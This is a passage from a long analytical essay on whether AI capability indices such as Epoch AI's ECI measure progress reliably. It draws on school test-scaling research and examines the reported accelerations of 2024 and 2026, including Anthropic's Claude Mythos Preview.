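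Epoch AI's main safeguard is its rule that a model needs at least four mid-range scores to receive an ECI, but the rule doesn't apply to the links between benchmarks. If a model qualifies through other tests, its 96% on an old test and 3% on a new one still help determine the estimated difference in difficulty between those two tests.

How much such scores matter depends on how noisy they are. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses Epoch AI's public code to calculate how precisely one score determines a model's ECI. A score of 50% on FrontierMath's tier 4 determines it to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% determines it only to within about 4. The calculation assumes equal noise at every score, which the paper acknowledges is a poor description of scores near 0% or 100%.

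Epoch AI now assumes that noise shrinks near the top and bottom of the score range. On that assumption, the 95% score would determine the ECI to within about 1.7 points and carry about a fifth of the weight of a mid-range score, compared with one twenty-eighth if noise were constant. The newer assumption is more realistic, but it also gives more influence to the scores for which the shape of the curve matters most.

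### A changing mix of subjects

An index can rise faster because the mix of subjects in its benchmarks has changed. Suppose models gain 20 points a year in coding and 5 in factual recall. An index that weights the two equally rises by 12.5 points a year. If new benchmarks raise the weight of coding to 80%, the index rises by 17 points a year, over a third faster, even though models are improving no faster in either subject.

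The ECI's weights depend partly on how people package questions. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight, even with the same questions and answers. MMLU covers 57 subjects but counts as one benchmark. It would have had about 57 times the influence if its designers had published each subject separately. Fitting the index to individual questions would avoid this problem, but developers often publish only a total score.

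Epoch AI now lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models in the settings that produce its index. This list is probably more current than the organisation's overview, which gives a count of 41 benchmarks. FrontierMath accounts for four of the 59 because its two groups of tiers each have an old and a new version. When a model has scores on both versions of a group, only the new one counts, so FrontierMath counts at most twice for any model.

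Krakauer also studied how a summary of AI ability changes as models and tests accumulate. The summary came from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Krakauer added the models in order of release, recalculated the weights each time and measured how far their direction had turned.

On a fixed set of four benchmarks, the direction never turned by more than 0.57 degrees in one step. After GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, was added to the set, the direction turned by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 entered the data. Krakauer calls the benchmarks a "moving battery" because the set that can distinguish between models keeps changing as old tests saturate.

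A turn of 6.4 degrees has only a modest effect. Suppose a model gains 10 units in the direction the old weights measured and 10 in a direction they ignored. The old summary would show a gain of 10, and the new one about 11. The result also depends heavily on one model, since leaving DeepSeek V3 out of the final set of 19 models turns the direction by 5.6 degrees.

The tendency of later models to be better at everything only partly explains the common factor. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, the share of variation that the factor accounted for on five benchmarks fell only from 90% to 77%. After removing the common factor itself, he found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. Removing an evenly weighted factor from five benchmarks forces the average to about −0.25 by arithmetic alone, so this result isn't good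 evidence for the specialised abilities that Krakauer infers beneath the general one. The remaining positive correlations, including those between MATH and GPQA Diamond and between GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, are more informative. They suggest that models of similar overall ability have different strengths.

The four-axis study tested this idea on more data. It gave each model separate abilities for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The four-ability fit predicted held-out scores much better than a single-ability fit, by a margin about 30 times its uncertainty. A single number therefore leaves out real differences between models, and its growth depends on how many benchmarks of each kind go into it.

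Only 6% of the possible scores were available, too few to identify the four abilities from the data alone. The fit produced one consistent set of abilities only after its designers added assumptions, including that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last, and by more after a longer gap. That assumption is reasonable for filling in missing data, but it is a bad starting point for judging whether progress has slowed. The data were especially weak for old tests, since nobody had run the eight benchmarks that best define the question-answering ability on any model released after mid-2024.

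The best evidence that composition does not drive the ECI's trend is a test in which Ho and colleagues refitted the index to 100 random selections of benchmarks. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64, so no small group of benchmarks is responsible for the rise.

### Do the distortions cancel out?

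If one benchmark makes progress look too fast and another makes it look too slow, a large enough collection might give the right answer. This works when the errors are independent. When benchmarks share a distortion, adding more of them soon stops helping. If the errors of n benchmarks have an average correlation of r, their average is as reliable as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent benchmarks. With a correlation of 0.3, twenty benchmarks are worth about three independent ones. Fifty-nine are worth 3.2, and no number would be worth more than 3.4.

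Nobody has measured this correlation, but there are good reasons to expect it. Benchmark designers test their drafts on the same few frontier models. They prefer questions whose answers are easy to check, and many write questions about mathematics, coding and reasoning. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their own collection is probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning. Random selection can't reveal a bias like this, because every selection contains it.

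Combining many benchmarks into one index can even make the problem worse, because it is then harder to see which tasks caused a rise. A sceptic might therefore prefer to record when a model first completes a given task, which requires no common unit.

Ho and colleagues checked for one possible shared distortion, that AI companies tune models to well-known tests or report only flattering results. They compared nine benchmarks on which leading companies had published scores with ten on which they had not, all from 2024 or later. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group. This difference is about 3 ECI points, or two to three months of progress, and could be due to chance. Tuning therefore seems a minor problem for the index, at least up to 2025. The comparison doesn't test whether newer benchmarks cover narrower ranges of difficulty.

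The strongest case for aggregation is that the index predicts something outside its own data. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models to relate capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then predicted the horizons of the rest. Their index explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data for the same test. Combining benchmarks clearly removes some of the noise in each one.

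The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can predict time horizons, the length of tasks models can handle, without equal steps on the index being equal steps in capability. Epoch AI says that when the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. Suppose a model at 130 can handle one-hour tasks. At that rate, a model at 140 can handle four-hour tasks, and one at 150 can handle sixteen-hour tasks. Both steps are 10 points, but the first adds three hours and the second adds twelve. The index predicts time horizons equally well whether we treat points or hours as the true measure of capability.

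The comparison is also less independent than it used to be. METR's time horizons were not among the 38 benchmarks in the original study, but they are now one of the 59 in the ECI, so the two agree partly because one is an input to the other.

Epoch AI's FAQ nevertheless describes the ECI as linear. According to the FAQ, a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a change in the trend's slope indicates faster or slower progress. The FAQ adds that other things people care about, such as time horizons, need not rise in proportion to the index. That caveat is right, but the claim of linearity then depends on the logistic curve and on how impressive a gain seems.

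People's impressions don't clearly support the claim. In a version of the fit that included models from before 2023, Ho and colleagues put GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 60% larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet they note that many people found it less impressive. They suggest two possible explanations. One is that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second step feel smaller, which would make impressions a poor way to check the scale. The other is that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable, which would cast doubt on the lower end of the scale.

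A fairer check would be to give judges unlabelled work from pairs of models 10 points apart, with some pairs low on the scale and others high. If judges saw equally large differences in quality at both ends, the claim of linearity would have some support independent of the logistic curve.

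## What did school testing learn from joining tests of rising difficulty?

School testers faced this problem decades before AI researchers did. Eight-year-olds and eleven-year-olds take different reading tests, so 70% on one doesn't mean the same as 70% on the other. Vertical scaling puts the tests for successive school grades on one scale, so that testers can measure how much pupils learn each year. The choice among reasonable scaling methods rarely affects whether pupils appear to improve, and it has little effect on which schools come out ahead. But it does affect how much pupils appear to improve, and sometimes whether a gap between two groups appears to be growing or shrinking.

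### How shared questions join the grades

Testers usually put some of the same questions on the tests for neighbouring grades. If these questions are on average 0.8 units too hard for the typical grade 3 pupil but match the ability of the typical grade 4 pupil, then the typical grade 4 pupil is 0.8 units ahead. Other shared questions link grade 4 to grade 5, and so on. Testers add up these differences to place every grade on the grade 3 scale, a method called chain linking.

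In *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, Briggs tries this on simulated pupils, whose true gains are known. Each grade has 1,000 pupils and a test of 20 questions, 10 of which also appear on the next grade's test. Between grades 3 and 6, the true gains from one grade to the next are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 units, and the chain gives 0.82, 0.57 and 0.40. The errors partly cancel, so the total is within 0.02 of the true 1.8.

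If the errors in different links are independent, they grow with the square root of the number of links, n:

error of the whole chain = √n × error of one link

For example, suppose pupils gain 0.5 units per grade and each link has a standard error of 0.1.

| Links | Total growth | Standard error of the total | Error as a share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 10% |
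| 9 | 4.5 | 0.30 | 7% |

A longer chain makes the average growth per grade more certain, although the position of the last grade becomes less certain. It doesn't help to compare one year's growth with the next. The difference between two neighbouring steps has a standard error of 0.14, so a step would have to be more than 50% larger than the one before it to be clear evidence that growth had sped up.

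Linking tests with different slopes also requires converting units, and errors in these conversions multiply. If each conversion is off by about 5% in a random direction, nine of them together are off by about 15%. If all nine are 5% too large, the last unit is off by 55%, and steady growth appears to speed up by more than half.

Linking errors sometimes fall in the same direction. *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* used data for grades 3 to 7 from i-Ready, a commercial mathematics test. Growth looked much larger when the linking questions came from the upper grade's material than when they came from the lower grade's. A likely reason is that teachers had covered the upper grade's material with the older pupils but not the younger ones. A longer chain would repeat this error at every link instead of averaging it out.

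### Does the spread of ability shrink or grow?

Testers have argued since the 1920s about whether abilities spread out as pupils get older. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone measured the spread by assuming that ability in each grade follows a normal distribution. If 50% of grade 3 pupils answer one question correctly and 16% answer a harder one correctly, the two questions are one standard deviation apart in that grade. If 69% and 50% of grade 4 pupils answer the same two questions correctly, the questions are only half a standard deviation apart in grade 4, so the spread there must be twice as large. In *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales* (1927), Thurstone found that the spread of language ability was more than twice as large among high-school seniors as among grade 2 children.

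Scales built with item response theory seemed to give the opposite answer. By the mid-1980s, they showed the spread shrinking in higher grades, as Briggs and Weeks (2009) recount in *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Modeling to the Creation of a Vertical Scale*. Some researchers blamed this "scale shrinkage" on software that estimated the weakest and strongest pupils' abilities badly. The psychometrician Wendy Yen suggested that tests for higher grades might draw on a wider mix of skills, which a single ability number can't represent.

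In a 1986 article quoted in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (Ballou, 2009), Yen drew the broader conclusion that testers could pick the best scale for a particular use, but "choosing the right scale is not an option". A child learns the names of letters one day, their sounds another day and the meanings of groups of letters later, and Yen saw no way to say how many units apart these achievements are.

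Later comparisons support Yen's caution. *A comparison of developmental scales based on Thurstone methods* (Williams, Pommerich and Thissen, 1998) applied several methods to the same North Carolina mathematics tests for grades 3 to 8. Average performance rose across grades with every method. The spread of scores generally fell with Thurstone's 1925 method, rose slightly with one version of his 1938 method, and showed no consistent pattern with the other version or with item response theory.

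Dadey and Briggs (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments*, compared 16 US states. The spread of scores tended to fall with grade in nine states for reading and in five for mathematics, usually only slightly. So neither shrinkage nor the large increase that Thurstone found is a general feature of item response theory.

### One set of answers, eight scales

Briggs and Weeks measured how much the testers' choices matter by building eight scales from the same answers to Colorado's reading tests. They followed one group of pupils from grade 3 in 2003 to grade 6 in 2006, and a second group one grade ahead. The data covered about 55,700 pupils per grade per year.

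The eight scales came from three choices with two options each:

- The formula for each question either had a common slope or allowed for different slopes and guessing.
- The linking method either fitted every test separately or fitted two years of the same grade together.
- Each pupil's ability was either the value that best explained the answers or an estimate pulled towards the average.

A competent tester might use any of the eight combinations. Yet average growth from grade 3 to grade 6 was 46% larger on one scale than on another (1.002 units versus 0.687). Dividing growth by the spread of scores brought the scales closer together, but growth from one grade to the next still differed between them by up to 0.2 standard deviations.

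The ranking of schools changed much less. Estimates of how much each school added to its pupils' progress had an average correlation of 0.95 across the scales. But switching between two of the scales moved 155 of 950 schools into or out of the "average" category for grade 5, so a ranking that is stable overall can still be unreliable for decisions about schools near a cut-off.

A companion article, *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* (2009), reports that growth slowed in later grades on all eight scales. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Briggs and Weeks point out, the scales were almost linear transformations of one another, so there was little chance that some would show growth slowing and others would not.

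Dadey and Briggs found the same slowdown in most states. In reading, average growth fell from 0.55 standard deviations between grades 3 and 4 to 0.29 between grades 7 and 8. But in two of the 16 states, the links between tests had put the average pupil in one grade below the average pupil in the grade before. The states and their test contractors adjusted the upper grade's scores to fit a smooth curve through the other grades, so the smooth growth in those scores partly reflected what the testers had expected.

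### How far can a scale bend?

Frederic Lord, a leading figure in item response theory, showed that bending a scale can even make the statistics tidier. In six sets of test data, Lord (1974) found in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory* that harder questions tended to have steeper slopes. He removed this pattern by stretching the upper part of the ability scale. Ballou gives one such transformation, where θ is the original ability and the new ability is proportional to

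−0.27 + 1.1694θ + 0.2252θ² + 0.0286θ³

Four equal steps from −2 to 2 on the original scale become steps of 0.69, 0.97, 1.42 and 2.05 on the new one. A pupil who improves steadily on the original scale therefore improves almost three times as fast over the last step as over the first on the new scale. Both scales fit the answers equally well, and Lord saw no firm reason to prefer the original.

Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, applied this idea to a disputed policy question. Published reading scores showed the gap between Black and white pupils widening from kindergarten to third grade. Bond and Lang used two national surveys, one of which followed 11,414 children, and searched for scales that kept the scores in the same order but made the gap grow as little or as much as possible.

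| Change in the gap, in standard deviations | Published scale | Smallest found | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children of the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth | +0.36 | −0.18 | +0.52 |
| Early Childhood Longitudinal Study | About +0.35 | +0.05 | +0.62 |

In the first survey, rescaling could turn a widening gap into a narrowing one. The scales that produced these extremes are strange, with long stretches where different scores count as nearly equal and a few big jumps. But the gap also narrowed on a more natural scale, the one on which an early vocabulary test best predicted kindergarten reading. When Bond and Lang used that scale, the gap went from 0.24 to 0.19 instead of from 0.25 to 0.61. That result is uncertain too, because 18% of the third-graders scored above the highest kindergarten score.

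The gap at a single age was sometimes much more certain than its growth. In the second survey, the third-grade gap was 0.51 on the scale that minimised growth and 0.73 on the scale that maximised it. The gap at the start of kindergarten varied much more, from 0.46 on the first scale to 0.11 on the second, which is why the gap's growth was so uncertain.

One remedy is to tie test scores to something outside the test. In *The Black–White Education Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7* (2018), Bond and Lang replaced each score with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually completed. On this scale, they found no racial component in how the gap changed over the first eight years of school. The scale has a clear unit, but it measures the education that reading scores predict, which may differ from how well children read.

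### Can data that fit well earn an interval scale?

Supporters of the Rasch model, which gives every question the same slope, argue that data can justify treating a scale's intervals as equal. Benjamin Wright explains in *Solving Measurement Problems with the Rasch Model* that the chance of a right answer in this model depends only on the difference between the person's ability and the question's difficulty.

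Suppose three pupils have these chances of answering two questions correctly:

| | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 27% |
| Ben | 73% | 50% |
| Cara | 88% | 73% |

Ben does as well on the harder question as Anna does on the easier one, so Ben's advantage over Anna exactly makes up for the extra difficulty. Cara's advantage over Ben makes up for the same extra difficulty, so the two advantages are equal. This argument depends only on which chances are equal and doesn't assume a logistic curve. If the same equality holds for every other pair of questions, the three pupils are equally spaced.

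Ballou sets out the general version, known as conjoint measurement. Given enough regularity of this kind, any scale that represents ability and difficulty by simple addition can change only its zero and its unit, which makes it an interval scale. The conditions are strict. If one question is harder than another for one pupil, it must be harder for every pupil, which fails when questions have different slopes. The conditions are also hard to check, because a pupil normally answers each question once, and one answer reveals little about the pupil's chance of getting it right.

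Even perfect data leave a choice that matters for claims about exponential growth. The Rasch model can express the odds of a right answer in two equivalent ways:

odds = e^(ability − difficulty) = e^ability ÷ e^difficulty

A pupil who gains one unit a year on the first version is improving steadily. If we call e^ability the pupil's "strength", that strength grows 2.7-fold every year. Both descriptions give identical predictions for every question. Whether the growth is steady or exponential depends on whether we compare ability and difficulty by subtraction or by division.

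The psychologist Joel Michell raises the more basic objection that psychometricians assume mental abilities are quantities, like length, when they should test whether this is true. A good fit to the Rasch model is not enough, because the model infers the distances between abilities from inconsistencies in pupils' answers. If pupils were perfectly consistent, each would pass every question below a certain difficulty and fail every question above it, and their answers would show only who was ahead of whom, not by how much. This is odd, because removing random error from a measurement should not destroy information about distance.

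Defenders of the Rasch model can reply that pupils' chances of answering correctly are facts about the pupils, and that a regular pattern in those chances needs an explanation. This is a fair defence of using the model to describe how pupils answer questions, but not of using it to measure how much they have learned.

### Pupils and AI models

The data behind school scales are much richer than those behind the ECI, although AI testing has some advantages of its own.

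| | Colorado reading tests | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Test-takers | About 55,700 pupils per grade and year | 264 models |
| Test material | 41 to 72 questions per test | 59 benchmarks, each treated as one question with partial credit |
| Links between tests | 7 to 22 shared questions | Models with scores on several benchmarks |
| Main influence on difficulty | School curriculum | Current models' performance |

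*Effects of Vertical Scaling Methods on Linear Growth Estimation* found that small samples of test-takers didn't badly distort growth estimates if tests had at least 20 questions. In the original study behind the ECI, the average model had scores on only about seven benchmarks. Each benchmark score summarises many questions, so it carries more information than a pupil's answer to one question, but it doesn't show which questions the model got right.

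A more important difference is where the difficulty steps come from. A grade 5 test follows what schools teach in grade 5. Unlike an AI benchmark filtered against current models, it doesn't automatically get harder when the test-takers improve.

Briggs and Weeks note that linking tests is easy when the same people take both, but that this is rarely practical in schools. AI researchers can do this because a model can take any number of tests without getting tired or learning from them, and an old model stays unchanged if its developer keeps it. Researchers can also run a model on the same question hundreds of times to estimate its chance of success, which would let them directly check the conditions for conjoint measurement.

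Running every surviving model on every benchmark would fill in most of the missing scores, but a chain would still be needed. The earliest models would score near zero on the newest tests and the latest models would score near the maximum on the oldest, so the measured distance between them would still depend on the tests and models in between.

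## Did AI progress speed up in 2024 and 2026, or did the tests change?

Researchers have reported two accelerations in the aggregate indices, one in spring 2024 and another that began in late 2025 or early 2026. Each time, new kinds of model and new kinds of test appeared within months of each other, so either could have made the indices rise faster. The 2024 acceleration appears in several measures and is probably at least partly real, though it followed an unusually slow year. The first evidence for the later acceleration came from a single model, and newer results suggest that the industry as a whole sped up less than the company that reported it.

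### The break in April 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by fitting two joined straight lines to the capability scores of record-setting models, with the date of the break estimated from the data. The fit put the break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. When they included the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio was about 1.7 and the break came in mid-2024.

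Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* repeats the analysis on the ECI, using models from December 2021 to December 2025. The estimated rate rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, with the break on 8 April 2024. These estimates are imprecise because only 17 models set a record in those four years. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one, and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. A line with a break still scored better than a single straight line in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity.

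METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, also began to grow faster. Ho and colleagues cite a fall in its doubling time from about 7 months to 4, which makes growth about 1.75 times as fast, while Epoch AI found a 40% speed-up from October 2024. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* tested the change by refitting the trend thousands of times, each time without a random fifth of the data points. A line with a change in slope clearly fitted better than a single straight line, so no small group of models can be responsible. But every reduced dataset came from the same set of tasks, so the tasks could still be the cause.

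### Did reasoning models cause it?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes the most careful case that such models caused the speed-up. It fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and judges each curve by how well it predicts later models. For three of the measures (the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

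The break in April came five months too early for this explanation, but that could be a side effect of the method. It fits two lines that have to meet, so a sudden jump in scores moves the meeting point earlier. At Epoch AI's rates, the lines separate by about 7 points a year, so a jump of 3 points in September would produce a bend in April. o1-mini beat the previous record by 4 points when it appeared.

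Progress also sped up among models without this kind of reasoning, which is harder to explain. The table uses the scores Epoch AI published with its analysis of the break.

| Non-reasoning models | ECI | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher (December 2021) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 104.0 to 125.8 | 17 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 125.8 to 128.3 | 2 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 128.3 to 137.2 | 11 |

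Progress nearly stopped for a year after GPT-4 and picked up again months before the first reasoning model. The early rate is very rough because Gopher's interval runs from 82 to 110, and measuring from the start and end of a lull exaggerates the contrast. Even so, the 2024 break looks partly like a recovery from a slow year, and that recovery began too early for reasoning models to explain it.

They do explain what happened next. In December 2024 o1 scored 142, while GPT-4.5 reached only 137 two months later.

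### Did new tests cause it?

The supply of new benchmarks rose abruptly at the same time. Of the 39 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list with release dates, only one came out between November 2022 and March 2024, while 22 came out between April 2024 and June 2025. Many of the new ones test mathematics, coding or multi-step tasks, which suit reasoning models. If those skills were improving fastest, giving them more weight would have made the index rise faster.

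Newer benchmarks also have steeper slopes, about 1.5 times those of older ones on average. That alone shouldn't bend the trend, because the fit estimates each benchmark's slope, but errors in those estimates would matter. The fit's penalty for extreme values pulls the slopes towards zero, and without it the newer benchmarks come out about twice as steep as the older ones.

Suppose the newer tests' curves are twice as steep as the older tests' curves, but the fit treats them as only 1.5 times as steep. A given rise in scores on the newer tests would then count as a third more capability than it should. Steady progress of 8.3 points a year would appear to speed up to about 11. Epoch AI found a rise to 15.5, so this error could account for about two-fifths of the break.

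The time horizon has a similar weak point, because METR combines very short software tasks with much longer ones. Suppose a longer task consists of 20 short actions and fails if any of them fails. When a model's success rate on each action rises from 95% to 97%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 36% to 54%. The same improvement therefore looks much faster once the longer tasks start to determine the score. Models' overall scores climb faster above about 25%, which is roughly the point where no short tasks are left to solve.

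The dates fit this explanation badly, though. In the METR data that Epoch AI published, GPT-4 averaged 36% on the tasks in March 2023 and had a time horizon of about five minutes. Frontier models had therefore moved on to the longer tasks more than a year before the trend bent. METR has since changed its task set, so the percentages would differ today, but five minutes is much longer than a single software action.

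### What WeirdML and the mathematics index add

The machine-learning test WeirdML V2 is a useful check because its trend doesn't depend on joining old tests to new ones. Epoch AI found no acceleration on it, and a single straight line fitted the results best. That would be expected if the acceleration seen elsewhere came from changing the tests. Attributing the acceleration to reasoning models would need an extra assumption to explain why WeirdML doesn't show it. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on WeirdML's conditions, which give models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest acceleration.

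The mathematics index keeps the subject fixed and still sped up, but the tests within mathematics changed as well. Of the index's main components, only MATH Level 5 dates from before 2024, and its slope is 30% to 40% lower than those of the newer tests. The acceleration could therefore come from faster AI progress or from the change in tests.

| Observation | If reasoning models were the cause | If new tests were the cause |
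|---|---|---|
| The ECI bends in April 2024 | Fits if they brought a sudden jump | Fits |
| Non-reasoning models speed up from May 2024 | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| o1 beats the later GPT-4.5 | Fits | Fits if the new tests favour reasoning |
| WeirdML V2 shows no bend | Fits if its setup holds reasoning models back | Fits |
| The mathematics index speeds up | Fits | Fits |
| The time horizon speeds up in 2024 | Fits | Predicts an earlier bend |

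The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations better than either alone. Reasoning models did much better than earlier models on problems where longer reasoning helps, and the new benchmarks contained more of these problems. Epoch AI points out that the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can train models directly on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may have accelerated less.

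### How often does the method find a false break?

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which progress doubles in speed in 2027, so they knew the true history. The simulation has 600 models and 30 benchmarks spread over ten years, and each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks. The program fits two joined lines and reports an acceleration if the second is steep enough compared with the first.

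With a moderate amount of noise, it detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect. Raising it from half the moderate level to four times the moderate level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models had sped up.

The method is prone to false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If there is a 20% chance that the pace of progress has doubled, and the method never misses a doubling, an alarm raises that chance to only 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations that need other evidence. The 2024 break fell just short of their threshold for an alarm, with a ratio of 1.95 rather than the required 2.

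Even the 38% false-alarm rate counts only bends produced by noise, not bends caused by a change in the tests. In the simulation, benchmark difficulty rises in a straight line whatever the models do, and each model has a single ability that all the tests measure. The simulation therefore can't produce a burst of new tests that favour the latest models, which is the main rival explanation for the 2024 break.

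The same assumption makes real accelerations look easier to detect than they are. In the simulation, rising scores on new tests soon reveal the acceleration, but real designers would respond with harder tests. The first scores on those tests would be near zero and would provide little information about capability. A simulation that better matched the dispute would keep capability rising steadily, add about 20 steep, reasoning-heavy tests in 2024, and count how often the method reports a break.

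### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners because of the model's skill at finding security flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) measures progress on an internal version of the ECI, which combines about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few tests and models link the private results to the public ones, so the scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

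To look for an acceleration, Anthropic split its record-setting models at a chosen date and calculated:

slope ratio = points gained per year after the date ÷ points gained per year before it

Anthropic tried three split dates, the releases of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio of the rate after the split to the rate before it ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, where 1 would mean no change. The rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the split at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the split at Claude Opus 4.6.

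The range is wide because the later line covers so little time. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026 and Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the steepest estimate depends on two models released two months apart. If the line joins them, one extra point on Mythos Preview's score adds 6 points a year to the slope and about 0.4 to the ratio. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, that slope would have been half as steep.

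The score was also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, and few were close to its level. Anthropic calls the supply of hard benchmarks a bottleneck, but it worried most about which benchmarks to include, because another reasonable selection could have given the model's strengths more or less weight. The shortage has continued. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in the METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

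Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards but did not credit AI with speeding up its research. It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, who said earlier models had given them little help. Its staff estimated Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because research also depends on computing power. Anthropic gave external reviewers more information but considers the details of the advances too sensitive to publish, so the public can't check the interviews.

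Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was back on the old trend. The line Anthropic drew through its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above that line, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. This made Mythos Preview look like a single jump, perhaps because it belonged to a new and larger class of model. But Opus 4.7 could not lower the slope ratio, because the calculation uses only record-setting models. It also came out too soon after Mythos Preview to show whether that model had sped up Anthropic's research.

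### What happened after Mythos Preview

By the autumn, a single jump no longer explained Anthropic's results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's index, including scores for unreleased models. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the doubling "has been obviously happening".

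In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data well. This version still has an acceleration, but a smaller one. Outsiders have little evidence for choosing between the two versions, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic was also catching up, which probably explains part of the difference. In October 2025, its best model on the public ECI was about 4 points behind the record, and by November 2026 Anthropic held the record. Closing that gap adds about 4 points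 a year to Anthropic's rate, roughly a quarter of its earlier pace, even if the frontier moves no faster.

The public index showed no second break through at least the middle of 2026. Epoch AI's September trend line, which rises 14 points a year, passes within about 2 points of every record up to Claude Fable 5 in June. If the pace of frontier progress had doubled in October 2025, the June record would have been about 9 points above that line.

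The records since then are higher. Epoch AI's recent scores, all from one version of the index, allow a rough comparison:

| Period | Record ECI | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 to August 2025 | 130 to 150 | 18 |
| August to November 2025 | 150 to 153 | 11 |
| November 2025 to November 2026 | 153 to 173 | 21 |

The last year was the fastest of the three periods. It was about 1.3 times as fast as the whole period from June 2024 to November 2025, which averages 16 points a year, and about 1.2 times as fast as the single period up to August 2025. Both figures are close to METR's 1.4 for all developers and well short of a doubling.

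The tests changed again in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for July announced 13 more benchmarks, seven of which feed into the ECI. Nine others, added the month before, cover areas such as cybersecurity and agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task by itself. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists its change to a Bayesian method as published on 4 November, five days before Anthropic released the record-setting Claude Fable 5.2. If models are improving most at agentic work, adding more tests of it would make the index rise faster, as reasoning tests may have done in 2024.

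Differences in subject may also explain why Anthropic's index rose faster than Epoch AI's public one. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while Epoch AI's contains more advanced mathematics. Epoch AI could estimate how much the new tests contribute by refitting the 2026 models on only the benchmarks that were in the index in 2025 and still have room for higher scores.

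## Can curve fitting show whether progress is exponential or levelling off?

A curve fitted to past results can rule out a low ceiling and give useful short-term forecasts. But an exponential and an S-curve are nearly identical until the S-curve nears its ceiling, so past data rarely show which one a trend will follow. In February 2026, three researchers fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and concluded that growth might already be slowing. Within months, new models far exceeded that curve's ceiling, although this didn't prove that growth was exponential.

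### Two reasons why a curve flattens

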